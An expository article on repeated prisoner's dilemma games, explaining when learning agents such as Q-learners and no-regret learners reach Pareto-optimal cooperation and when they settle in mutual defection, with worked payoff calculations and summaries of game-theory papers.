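# When learning agents reach Pareto-optimal outcomes and when they stay trapped in mutual defection

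## Repeated games, learning agents and Pareto optimality

In a repeated game, the same players play one game repeatedly, and each sees the result of every round before choosing again. A learning agent is a player that changes how it plays based on those results. When two learning agents play a game in which each can gain at the other's expense, they may settle into cooperation that suits both, or into a conflict that neither leaves even though both would like to. Economists, game theorists and machine learning researchers have tried to work out which learning rules lead to each outcome.

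In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play what later became the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people would learn to reach what is now called a Nash equilibrium. The colleagues did not settle on that equilibrium. In comments on a draft of the results, John Nash doubted that human players could reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also described an indefinitely long version of the game in which cooperation, backed by a threat, is an equilibrium.

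### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The running game is the following version, which Conitzer also uses in *Repeated games*. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional names: the temptation T = 3 for defecting alone, the reward R = 2 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating alone. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is strictly dominant because it gives Row a higher payoff, here by exactly 1, whatever Column does. The same is true for Column. If both players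 follow this reasoning and defect, each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a single round of the running example, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

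A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. Suppose Column cooperates with probability q. Row's best response is to defect, which earns 1 + 2q on average. This is lowest when Column never cooperates, and Row then earns 1. Each player's minimax payoff is therefore 1, the same as the payoff from mutual defection. No equilibrium of the one-shot or repeated game can give a player less, because the player could do better by always defecting.

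### Which outcomes are Pareto-optimal

One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for everyone and strictly better for someone. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome dominates it, so any change that helps one player must hurt another. Shoham and Leyton-Brown motivate the definition by imagining each player's payoff in a different currency, with unknown exchange rates. Ten units of one currency and three of another are better than nine and three, but nobody can rank ten and three against nine and five without the exchange rate. Because Pareto dominance leaves such pairs unranked, there are usually several optima and no single best outcome.

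A Pareto-optimal outcome need not be cooperative. In the running game, mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal, but so are the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other. When Row gets 3 and Column gets 0, every other outcome gives Row less. The total is 3, compared with 4 from mutual cooperation, but Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the total or on how evenly it is split. A learner that always cooperates with a partner who always defects has therefore reached a Pareto-optimal outcome. Mutual defection, the equilibrium, is the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal, which Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham present in *Pareto Optimality* as the paradox of the prisoner's dilemma.

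Over many rounds, players can also mix outcomes, and their average payoffs are what matter. If Row's average is plotted on the horizontal axis and Column's on the vertical, the four cells of the table become the corners of a diamond, with (0, 3) at the top left, (2, 2) at the upper right, (3, 0) at the bottom right and (1, 1) at the lower left. Every point on or inside the diamond is feasible. For example, alternating between mutual cooperation and Column's exploitation of Row yields (1, 2.5). The Pareto-optimal averages are the points on the two upper-right edges, which meet at (2, 2). As the averages move away from that corner along either edge, one player loses 2 for every 1 the other gains.

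If the players take turns exploiting each other, each averages 1.5, which puts the outcome inside the diamond. Although every round is Pareto-optimal, the arrangement as a whole is not, because steady cooperation would give both players 2. This follows from a condition theorists often include in the repeated dilemma, that R be at least the mean of T and S.

### Repetition and the discount factor

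Repetition changes nothing if both players know when the game will end and reason with full confidence in each other's rationality. They defect in the last round, as they would in a one-round game. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument depends on a known last round, so theorists usually assume either that the game goes on forever while players care less about later payoffs, or that it continues after each round with some fixed probability. The mathematics is nearly the same, and both versions can be described with a single number, the discount factor γ. A payoff one round away counts γ times as much as a payoff now, a payoff two rounds away γ² times as much, and so on. A player with γ near 1 is patient. A payoff of 2 every round adds up to 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.9, and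 multiplying such a sum by 1 − γ converts it back to a payoff per round.

A strategy for the repeated game specifies an action after every possible history. Four simple strategies appear throughout the literature. The last four columns show the action each strategy prescribes after each outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move listed first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| Strategy | Rule | CC | CD | DC | DD |
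|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect whatever happens | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other's last move | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) | Repeat the last action after a good payoff (2 or 3), change it after a bad one (0 or 1) | C | D | D | C |

### The folk theorem

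Suppose both players use grim trigger. As long as neither defects, each collects 2 per round, worth 2/(1 − γ) in all. A player who defects now gets 3 once and then 1 for ever after, worth 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying through by 1 − γ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2γ, or γ ≥ 1/2. With γ = 0.9, cooperating yields 20 and defecting yields 12, so the threat deters defection. With γ = 0.3, cooperating yields about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4, so it does not. For general payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

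This is one instance of the folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state the version with discounting in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If the players are patient enough, any feasible average payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff can be achieved in some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. The proof generalises grim trigger. Everyone follows a plan that produces the chosen averages, and if one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff for ever. A patient player would lose more from this punishment than they could gain from a single deviation.

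Carrying out the punishment might hurt the punishers, who would then have no reason to go through with it. Theorists therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies remain best responses after every history, including histories that should never occur. Grim trigger qualifies because the punishment it prescribes, mutual defection, is already an equilibrium of the single round. Tit-for-tat also supports cooperation from γ = 1/2, but above that value it is not subgame-perfect. After one stray defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and the player whose turn it is to retaliate would earn more by cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes for only one round, and *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition for it to be an equilibrium as γ > (T − R)/(R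 − P). In the running game the right-hand side is 1, so the condition fails at any γ below 1. A defector gains 1 at once and loses 1 a round later, and because the later loss is discounted, defecting is worthwhile.

On the diagram, the minimax payoffs cut off both long ends of the diamond, leaving a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). Permanent one-sided exploitation, at (3, 0) or (0, 3), lies outside it because the exploited player could secure 1 by defecting. Patient players can sustain any outcome in the region's interior, including many poor ones. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every value of γ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the theorem's corollary that, for any fraction between 0 and 1, some equilibrium has the players cooperating with each other in exactly that fraction of rounds.

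Jindani (2024), in *Learning efficient equilibria in repeated games*, calls this a problem of indeterminacy. Many payoffs are possible, and many pairs of strategies can produce each of them. It would not help much if both players were determined to reach the Pareto-optimal edge, since different points on it favour different players. The forum post *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* describes how this can go wrong. Suppose Row insists on a cycle in which Row defects against a cooperating Column once every four rounds, which gives Row an average of 2.25 and Column 1.5. Column insists on the mirror image, and each backs the demand with grim trigger. Either plan would give both players more than 1, but the first time the plans conflict, each player sees a deviation and both defect for ever.

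Knowing that players are in equilibrium, then, does not settle whether they cooperate. For that one has to look at how they got there.

### Computing an equilibrium and learning a strategy

Someone who knows the whole payoff table can calculate an equilibrium. For two players who care about long-run averages, Conitzer's method finds each player's minimax payoff, picks a feasible point that gives both at least that much, has the players rotate through the outcomes that produce it, and punishes any deviation permanently. A computer can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some power of the size of the game. In the running game, the minimax payoffs are 1 and 1, the point (2, 2) gives both players more, and the punishment is defection. Finding an equilibrium is harder in one-round games. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, lists computing a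 Nash equilibrium as PPAD-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Whoever runs the recipe must do the hard part, which is to choose one of the many points and give both players their strategies. Two learners have no one to do this for them. Each must learn a strategy using only its own experience of play, and perhaps the payoff table, while the other is doing the same.

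Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, distinguish two things an agent in this position can learn. In what they call model-based learning, the agent learns the opponent's strategy. It starts with some model of that strategy, plays a best response to it, observes what the opponent does, revises the model and repeats. In fictitious play, the oldest rule of this type, the model is a tally of the opponent's past actions. If the opponent has cooperated in three rounds out of five, the agent treats it as a player who cooperates with probability 0.6.

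The alternative, model-free learning, skips the opponent and estimates how well the agent's own actions pay. Q-learning is the standard example. In the version that Bertrand and colleagues study, the agent remembers only the previous round, so it can be in four situations (CC, CD, DC, DD) with two actions in each. It keeps a table of eight numbers, the Q-values, each an estimate of the discounted payoff from taking that action in that situation and choosing well afterwards. Usually it takes the action with the higher number, and with a small probability ε it tries the other. After each round it adjusts the entry it has just used:

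Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ].

Here s is the old situation, a the action, r the payoff, s′ the new situation and α a step size. Suppose both players have just defected and the agent's entry for cooperating in that situation is 10. The agent cooperates, the other player defects, and the agent's payoff is 0. If the best entry in the new situation is also 10, then with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 the estimated value of cooperating after mutual defection falls from 10 to 10 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10) = 9.9.

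The line between a learner and an ordinary strategy is blurry. Tit-for-tat also reacts to events, and Shoham and colleagues remark that most strategies for a repeated game contain some sort of learning rule. A workable distinction is that tit-for-tat always responds to the same last round in the same way, whereas a Q-learner may respond to it differently in rounds 10 and 1,000 because its table has changed.

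Those changes also alter what the other agent has to learn. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. The payoffs are (1, 0) for Up-Left, (3, 2) for Up-Right, (2, 1) for Down-Left and (4, 0) for Down-Right. Down is strictly dominant, but if the row player keeps choosing it, the column player will soon learn to answer Left, which gives the row player 2. A row player who keeps choosing Up may instead teach the column player to answer Right, and earn 3. In their view, learning in such settings cannot be separated from teaching, and methods that work well for a single agent in a fixed environment may not work here.

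Bertrand and colleagues list only three symmetric policies at which Q-learners with one round of memory can settle when they play against copies of themselves: always defect, grim trigger and, in dilemmas that meet the condition above, win-stay, lose-shift. All three are subgame-perfect equilibria. Which one the learners reach depends on the dynamics of the learning rule, including the initial Q-values.

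## What it means for learners to converge to a Pareto-optimal outcome

Theorists who say that two learners converge to a Pareto-optimal outcome may mean any of several things, some of which are compatible with mutual defection. The phrase does not specify what converges, how long convergence may take, which partners the claim covers, or which of the many Pareto-optimal outcomes count.

### Actions, averages and shares of time

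In the strictest sense, learners converge to a Pareto-optimal outcome if they play it in every round from some point on, or if the probability that they play it tends to 1. Machine learning researchers call this last-iterate convergence. A weaker definition requires only that their average play over all rounds so far converge to the outcome. Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* that a guarantee about average play doesn't tell us how the learners will play in any given round.

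Suppose that in the running game both players cooperate except in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when both defect. After 1,024 rounds they have defected 11 times, and each has an average payoff of 1.99. The average tends to 2, but their actions never converge, because they always defect again later.

Last-iterate convergence is a stronger property, but it does not imply a good outcome. Exponential weights, the learning rule Wang and colleagues study, multiplies the odds of each action by a factor that grows with its expected payoff. In the running game, defection always yields 1 more than cooperation, so with a step size of 0.1 the odds of defecting rise by a factor of e^0.1 every round. A player who starts at even odds defects with probability above 99% after 50 rounds. Wang and colleagues prove that play converges to the dominant action exponentially fast in every symmetric two-action game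 where one action is strictly dominant.

Some learning rules never stop experimenting, so no outcome can be final. For these rules, theorists study the share of time the players spend in each state of the learning process as the rate of experimentation ε goes to zero. A state that keeps a positive share in this limit is stochastically stable. If two learners leave mutual defection about once every 1/ε rounds, but leave mutual cooperation only about once every 1/ε² rounds, they cooperate for a share 1/(1 + ε) of the time, which is about 99% when ε = 0.01.

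In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) prove a theorem of this type for players who test their beliefs about each other after every long block of play. Players replace any belief that fails the test. They also experiment by occasionally replacing a belief that passes, and they do this less often when they expect to earn more. If everyone's experimentation responds to payoffs in the same way, the players spend nearly all blocks near equilibria that maximize the worst-off player's payoff.

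### Far in the future, or for a patient player

In the example with ε = 0.01, learners who start in mutual defection take about 100 rounds to escape, and this wait grows without bound as ε shrinks. How much the wait matters depends on γ. One can hold γ fixed and let the number of rounds go to infinity, or count the whole discounted payoff from round 1 and let γ go to 1.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues for letting γ go to 1 in the comments on Finnveden's (2019) forum post *Formalising decision theory is hard*. If an agent cares mostly about the next thousand years, Kosoy writes, its success a million years from now matters little. Taking the limit of infinite time would mean evaluating the agent on that distant future. Kosoy adds that an agent that starts out ignorant needs a γ near 1 anyway to have time to learn.

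In the running game, the two limits can give very different results. If both players defect for 100 rounds and then cooperate forever, they converge to mutual cooperation as time goes to infinity. But with γ = 0.9, the rounds after the hundredth have a combined weight of 0.00003, so each player's payoff per round is 1.00003. With γ = 0.999, it is 1.90. If players with γ = 0.9 instead cooperate for 100 rounds and then defect forever, they converge to mutual defection as time goes to infinity, but each player's payoff per round is 1.99997. If the cooperative phase lasts 1/(1 − γ)² rounds for every γ, the payoff tends to 2 as γ goes to 1, even though the players end up defecting at each fixed γ.

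A claim about γ going to 1 therefore requires players to learn quickly relative to their patience. If they need 1/(1 − γ) rounds to escape mutual defection, each player's payoff approaches about 1.37 rather than 2. Kosoy's ideal is an algorithm that doesn't take γ as an input but has a guarantee that depends on γ.

### Copies, a population, or anyone

Most positive results are about self-play, where all agents use the same learning algorithm. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) object in *Efficient learning equilibrium* that, outside cooperative systems, there is no reason to expect this of agents from different designers.

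At the other extreme, one could require a learner to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome with every partner. In the running game, Row can do this by always cooperating. If Column cooperates in a share q of the rounds, the average payoffs are 2q for Row and 3 − q for Column. That point lies on the edge between (0, 3) and (2, 2), so it is Pareto-optimal whatever Column does. But Row gets 0 against a partner who always defects. To get the minimax payoff of 1 against this partner, Row has to defect in nearly every round, and the average payoffs are then (1, 1), which is not Pareto-optimal. So no learner can guarantee both a Pareto-optimal outcome and its minimax payoff against every partner.

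A learner also can't be guaranteed to do as well as possible against every opponent. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe two opponents that show why. The copier repeats the learner's first move forever, and the contrarian forever plays the opposite of that move. In the running game, a learner that cooperates once and then defects can average 3 against the copier, but a learner that opens with cooperation can average at most 1 against the contrarian. The learner has to choose its first move before it has any evidence about which opponent it faces.

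In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham (2004) set different requirements for a learner depending on its opponent. Against a class of opponents chosen in advance, the learner should approach the payoff of a best response. Against any other opponent, it should get at least its security level, the most it can guarantee itself, which in a two-player game equals the minimax payoff. They add a separate requirement for self-play. According to the *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), most algorithms with proven guarantees both in self-play and against other opponents "propose, then adapt". The agent proposes a solution on which copies of itself would coordinate, then adapts if its partner turns out not to be a copy.

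*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) uses an intermediate criterion, under which a learner paired with any member of a population of agents must, with high probability, do at least as well as a Pareto-efficient benchmark. Training by self-play may not meet this criterion because the strategies can overfit to each other.

### Which outcomes count as success

The target remains ambiguous. The table compares the running game with a variant that changes only the temptation payoff T, setting it to 5. In the variant, defection is still strictly dominant and the minimax payoff is 1, as before. Each pair in the table shows the players' long-run average payoffs.

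| Target | Running game (T = 3) | Variant (T = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Any Pareto-optimal average | The edges from (0, 3) through (2, 2) to (3, 0) | The line from (0, 5) to (5, 0) |
| Pareto-optimal, with at least the minimax payoff for each | From (1, 2.5) through (2, 2) to (2.5, 1) | From (1, 4) to (4, 1) |
| Largest total payoff | Only (2, 2) | The whole line from (0, 5) to (5, 0) |
| Nash equilibrium of one round | (1, 1), not Pareto-optimal | (1, 1), not Pareto-optimal |

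In the running game, steady cooperation meets the first three targets. With T = 5 it meets none of them, because players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5, more than they would get from steady cooperation. Within a single round of this variant, however, mutual cooperation is still Pareto-optimal, since no other cell is better for both players. A theorem about single-round outcomes would therefore classify the same learners differently from a theorem about averages. Requiring actions to settle would also rule out turn-taking.

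With discounting, the player who is exploited first gets 5γ/(1 + γ) per round from turn-taking, which exceeds the 2 from cooperation only if γ is above 2/3. Turn-taking is still easier to enforce. If both players use grim trigger, an exploited player who defects gets 1 per round from then on, so turn-taking is an equilibrium when γ ≥ 1/4, while steady cooperation needs γ ≥ 3/4.

The outcome with the largest total payoff can also leave one player with less than it could guarantee itself. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) gives a dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.8 and mutual defection gives each 0.3. A lone defector gets 1.8, and the exploited player gets 0.1 if it is player 1 and 0 if it is player 2. The largest total, 1.9, leaves player 1 with 0.1, though it could guarantee itself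 0.3, its security level, by defecting. The paper therefore aims for the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security levels. In this game, the solution mixes the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other, and each player gets about 0.92. The solution is (2, 2) in the running game and (2.5, 2.5) in the variant.

Their algorithm reaches this target in self-play without knowing the payoffs in advance. The total shortfall after n rounds grows roughly as n^(2/3), and they prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate by more than a logarithmic factor. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

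A Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium seems to be the most demanding target, and the one-round prisoner's dilemma has none. Researchers can turn to the repeated game, where the folk theorem shows that such equilibria exist if the players are patient enough. Or they can compare equilibria only with other equilibria, in which case mutual defection counts as Pareto-optimal because it is the only equilibrium. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) defines compatible agents through the Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria of the one-round game. If equilibria are compared only with each other, this definition makes two agents who always defect compatible in the prisoner's dilemma.

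*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) also weakens Pareto optimality. It studies equilibria in which players randomise, and proves that if such an equilibrium is stable under a broad class of learning rules, no joint change would make every player better off, "up to strategic equivalence". This qualification removes any part of a player's payoff that the player's own action cannot affect. In the running game, a player's payoff is 1 for defecting plus 2 if the other cooperates. Removing the 2 leaves out the harm that defecting does to the other player, which is what makes the game a dilemma. Without the 2, mutual defection is the best outcome for both players, so it meets the paper's definition of strategic Pareto optimality, although the theorem does not cover it because nobody randomises.

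In their survey of earlier work, Wang and Wu list some learning rules that select the equilibrium with the largest total payoff. Other rules they list, such as the one with "content" and "discontent" states, select the outcome with the largest total payoff, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

### Conventions in coordination games

*Learning Near-Pareto-Optimal Conventions in Polynomial Time* (Wang and Sandholm, 2003) defines Pareto optimality by comparing equilibria with each other. It studies coordination games with N actions per player and N strict Nash equilibria, called conventions. An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does strictly worse. A convention is Pareto-optimal if no other convention Pareto-dominates it.

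In one example, two agents can split a coin. Each demands 0.4 or 0.6 of it, or opts out, and bargaining costs each agent 0.1. If one demands 0.4 and the other 0.6, they get 0.3 and 0.5. If both demand 0.6, each gets −0.1, and if both opt out, each gets 0. The three conventions are the two unequal splits and both opting out. Both splits are Pareto-optimal, but each agent prefers the one that gives it more.

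The agents start without knowing the payoffs, which may be noisy. They first try joint actions at random until their estimates are precise enough to identify every convention. Each agent then sets all payoffs to zero except those of the Pareto-optimal conventions, so neither has a reason to aim for a worse one. To choose among the remaining conventions, each agent samples k of the last m plays, works out a best response to the sample and plays it k times. Once they have played the same convention for k rounds in a row, they keep playing it permanently. If m is at least 4k, then with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agents reach a convention that no other beats by more than a small margin for both agents. This takes time polynomial in N, m, k and the required precision. The theorem covers only self-play.

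A second version works when agents see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs. Wang and Sandholm show that when these agents keep making occasional random moves, strictly dominated conventions are not stochastically stable.

The prisoner's dilemma isn't a coordination game in this sense, since it has two actions and one equilibrium. It becomes one if the players choose between whole strategies. With γ = 0.9, two grim-trigger players get 2 per round and two permanent defectors get 1. When a grim-trigger player faces a permanent defector, the first gets 0.9 and the second 1.2. Both pairs of matching strategies are now strict equilibria, and mutual grim trigger is the Pareto-optimal convention. Applying the theorem this way would require restarting the repeated game for every trial, which two learners in the middle of a single long game can't do.

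### Learning algorithms that are in equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz treat choosing a learning algorithm as a move in a game between designers. In an efficient learning equilibrium, neither designer gains noticeably by switching to another algorithm, whatever the payoffs of the underlying game turn out to be. "Efficient" refers to speed. Within a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions and the required precision, each player must average nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, and any gain from switching algorithms must have become negligible.

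They prove that such an equilibrium exists when players see each other's actions and payoffs. If each player has k actions, the two players first spend k² rounds trying every pair of actions, then use a shared procedure to compute a Nash equilibrium and keep playing it. If one deviates, the other tries to minimise the deviator's payoff. The punisher assumes that any unknown payoffs are as bad as possible for the deviator, plays the best strategy under that assumption, and replaces each assumed payoff with the true one when that pair of actions is first played.

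In the running example, exploration takes four rounds. The players then compute the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game and defect forever. They have learned quickly, neither designer has a reason to switch, and both players get 1. The definition also permits cooperation, because it sets only a lower bound on payoffs, but it does not favour it.

The Pareto version of the concept replaces the Nash payoff with the largest total payoff and lets players pay each other. With free transfers, an arrangement is Pareto-optimal exactly when its total payoff is as large as possible. In the running game, the players cooperate and make no payments. In the lopsided dilemma of Tossou and colleagues, they would choose the outcome that gives 0.1 to player 1 and 1.8 to player 2. Player 2 would then pay 0.65 a round to player 1, leaving player 1 with 0.75 and player 2 with 1.15. Without payments, the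 players could not reach the same total by alternating between outcomes and still give player 1 the 0.3 it can guarantee itself.

Neither version is guaranteed to exist if players cannot see each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz construct two games in which Row's payoffs are identical. The only equilibrium gives Row 6 and Column 9 in the first game, and 1 and 500 in the second. Row cannot tell the games apart, so Column can act in the first game as if it were the second. Column then gets 10 instead of 9, and Row gets 1 instead of 6. Wang and Sandholm obtain their positive result under the same limits on information partly because they assume that both agents follow the algorithm, without requiring that following it be in either agent's interest.

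### Pareto-optimal algorithms

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) applies the term Pareto-optimal to algorithms. A learner knows its own payoffs but not its opponent's, and commits to an algorithm. The opponent sees the algorithm and plays to maximize its own long-run payoff. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every possible type of opponent and more against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it. This definition compares only the learner's payoffs against different types of opponent, whereas the ordinary definition compares the payoffs of all players.

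Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal. In the long run, a learner using such an algorithm could not have raised its average payoff by replacing every use of one action with another. Several popular learning rules, including exponential weights, are dominated in some games. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal algorithms, so Pareto-optimality alone does not identify a best one. A follow-up, *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), looks for the best algorithm when the learner has a probability distribution over opponents. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) extends the optimality result to a wider class of games.

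In the running game, "always defect" is a Pareto-optimal algorithm. Defection is the best reply to everything, so a permanent defector never has swap regret. An opponent with the ordinary payoffs of the dilemma will also defect, so a Pareto-optimal algorithm can lead to mutual defection. Grim trigger would earn 2 against this opponent, but it does not dominate permanent defection because it does worse against some other opponents. For example, an opponent who wants to cooperate no matter what, and slightly prefers that the learner cooperate too, gives a grim-trigger player 2 and a permanent defector 3.

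"Always cooperate", by contrast, leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome with every partner in the running game, but it is dominated as an algorithm. A learner could improve on it by letting the opponent signal, with an agreed pattern of opening moves, that it wants to cooperate while the learner defects. Only an opponent who likes that arrangement would ask for it, and it gives the learner 3, the highest payoff in the table. The amended algorithm never earns less than unconditional cooperation, and it earns more against an opponent who wants the learner to do well.

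## Why reward-maximising learners end in mutual defection

A reward-maximising learner can end in mutual defection in two ways. It may evaluate its actions as if the other player's moves were fixed, in which case defection always looks better. Or it may account for the other player's reactions, but learn them from a partner that defects whatever the learner does.

### No-regret learning

A learner's regret is the amount it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round against the moves the other player actually made, minus what it did earn. A no-regret learner's average regret per round tends to zero against any sequence of moves. This guarantee is attractive because it assumes nothing about the other player.

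In the running game, Row earns exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever Column does. Each round in which Row cooperates therefore adds 1 to its total regret, and its average regret is the share of rounds in which it cooperated. A no-regret learner's average regret tends to zero, so its rate of cooperation does too. Two such learners must therefore end in mutual defection, whichever learning rules they use. The argument fails only for learners that pursue something else, such as a payoff they regard as good enough.

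A learner using exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights, quickly stops cooperating. In the earlier example, with even odds at the start and a step size of 0.1, the probability of cooperating falls to 0.7% after 50 rounds. Even if the game never ends, the learner cooperates only about seven times on average. The odds shift in the same way whatever the other player does, so the learner would stop cooperating just as fast against a partner who rewards cooperation.

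Regret leaves such rewards out because it holds the other player's moves fixed. Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds against grim trigger.

| Learner's play | Payoff earned | Best single action against the same moves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3 + 99 × 1 = 102 | Defect, 102 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 100 × 2 = 200 | Defect, 300 | 100 |

Against grim trigger, a learner who always cooperates earns nearly twice as much as one who always defects, yet only the cooperator has regret. That regret assumes the cooperator could have earned 300 by defecting while the other player kept cooperating, but grim trigger would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. A stricter measure, policy regret, compares the learner's payoff with what a fixed action would have earned once the other player's reactions are included. By that measure, permanent defection has a regret of 98 and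 permanent cooperation has none.

No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Two opponents from Brafman and Tennenholtz, a copier and a contrarian, are enough to show this, because they respond to the learner's first move in opposite ways for the rest of the game. To keep policy regret low, a learner has to start with some assumption about how its partner will react, from either a prior over opponents or a model of how the partner learns.

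### Q-learning without memory

A Q-learning agent estimates the discounted value of everything that follows an action, but if it cannot remember the last round, it cannot make its behaviour depend on what its partner did. It has only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses such agents in the donation game, where cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, however much the agents explore. The running game is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff.

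The agents can nevertheless spend a long time cooperating. If they start with high enough estimates and explore in less than a fraction 1 − √(c/b) of rounds (29% in the running game), they settle where each agent's estimates for cooperation and defection are equal. While both cooperate, each agent rarely tries defection, so its estimate for defection rises slowly. When that estimate overtakes the one for cooperation, both agents start defecting, their payoffs drop, and the estimate for defection soon falls back. As exploration goes to zero, they cooperate in nearly every round.

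Geng and colleagues call this a pseudo-equilibrium. Defection is the better action throughout, and the agents miss this only because they try defecting too rarely. The effect disappears when they explore more.

### Why a lone cooperative move fails

As described earlier, an agent with one round of memory uses an eight-entry Q-table. After each round, it moves the entry it just used a fraction α of the way towards the sum of its payoff and γ times the highest entry for the new situation.

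Suppose two such agents have settled into mutual defection with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. If we ignore the small effect of rare experiments, each entry for defecting is 10, the value of getting 1 every round forever. Each entry for cooperating is 9, because the agent gets 0 now, followed by a future worth 0.9 × 10.

If Row now tries cooperating, it gets 0, which is 1 less than it would have got by defecting. Its target is 9, so its estimate for cooperating stays low. Column defects and gets 3, so its target is 3 + 9 = 12, and its entry for defecting after mutual defection rises from 10 to 10.2. In the next round, defecting again has the higher value in both tables.

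Each agent's entry for cooperating rises above 9 only if both agents happen to cooperate in the same round. The target is then 2 + 9 = 11, and the entry rises from 9 to 9.2. Seven such rounds in a row would lift it above 10. But if each agent experiments in 1% of rounds, its partner also cooperates in only one of every hundred experiments, and the other 99 move the entry back towards 9.

More patience doesn't change this. The gap between the two entries is P − S, which is 1 at every γ, because a partner who always defects will defect next round whatever the agent does now.

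### Which strategies two learners can settle on

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) work out where learning can stop if the players take turns learning the best reply to each other's fixed strategy. For each of the 16 deterministic strategies with one round of memory, they solve for the Q-values of a player whose opponent uses that strategy, then check whether the strategy always chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

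Only permanent defection, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift pass. Each does so under the same condition on γ that makes it an equilibrium of the repeated game. In the running game, grim trigger is the only cooperative strategy that passes.

Tit-for-tat fails because a stray defection starts a cycle of retaliation. At γ = 0.9, a player about to be punished gets 14.2 by continuing the cycle and 18 by cooperating from then on. A learner facing tit-for-tat therefore learns to cooperate unconditionally, and a partner who is still learning can then exploit that learner.

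Usui and Ueda also ran Q-learning against fixed partners, with T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the learner adopted the same strategy at γ = 0.9 and permanent defection at γ = 0.2, as the theory predicts. Against grim trigger at γ = 0.2, it should have learned to defect but learned grim trigger instead. Its first defection ended cooperation permanently, so it received the reward for defecting after mutual cooperation only once, and one update was too little to correct a Q-value that had started at 0. When the grim-trigger player made mistakes 1% of the time, cooperation could restart, so the learner got more evidence and learned to defect.

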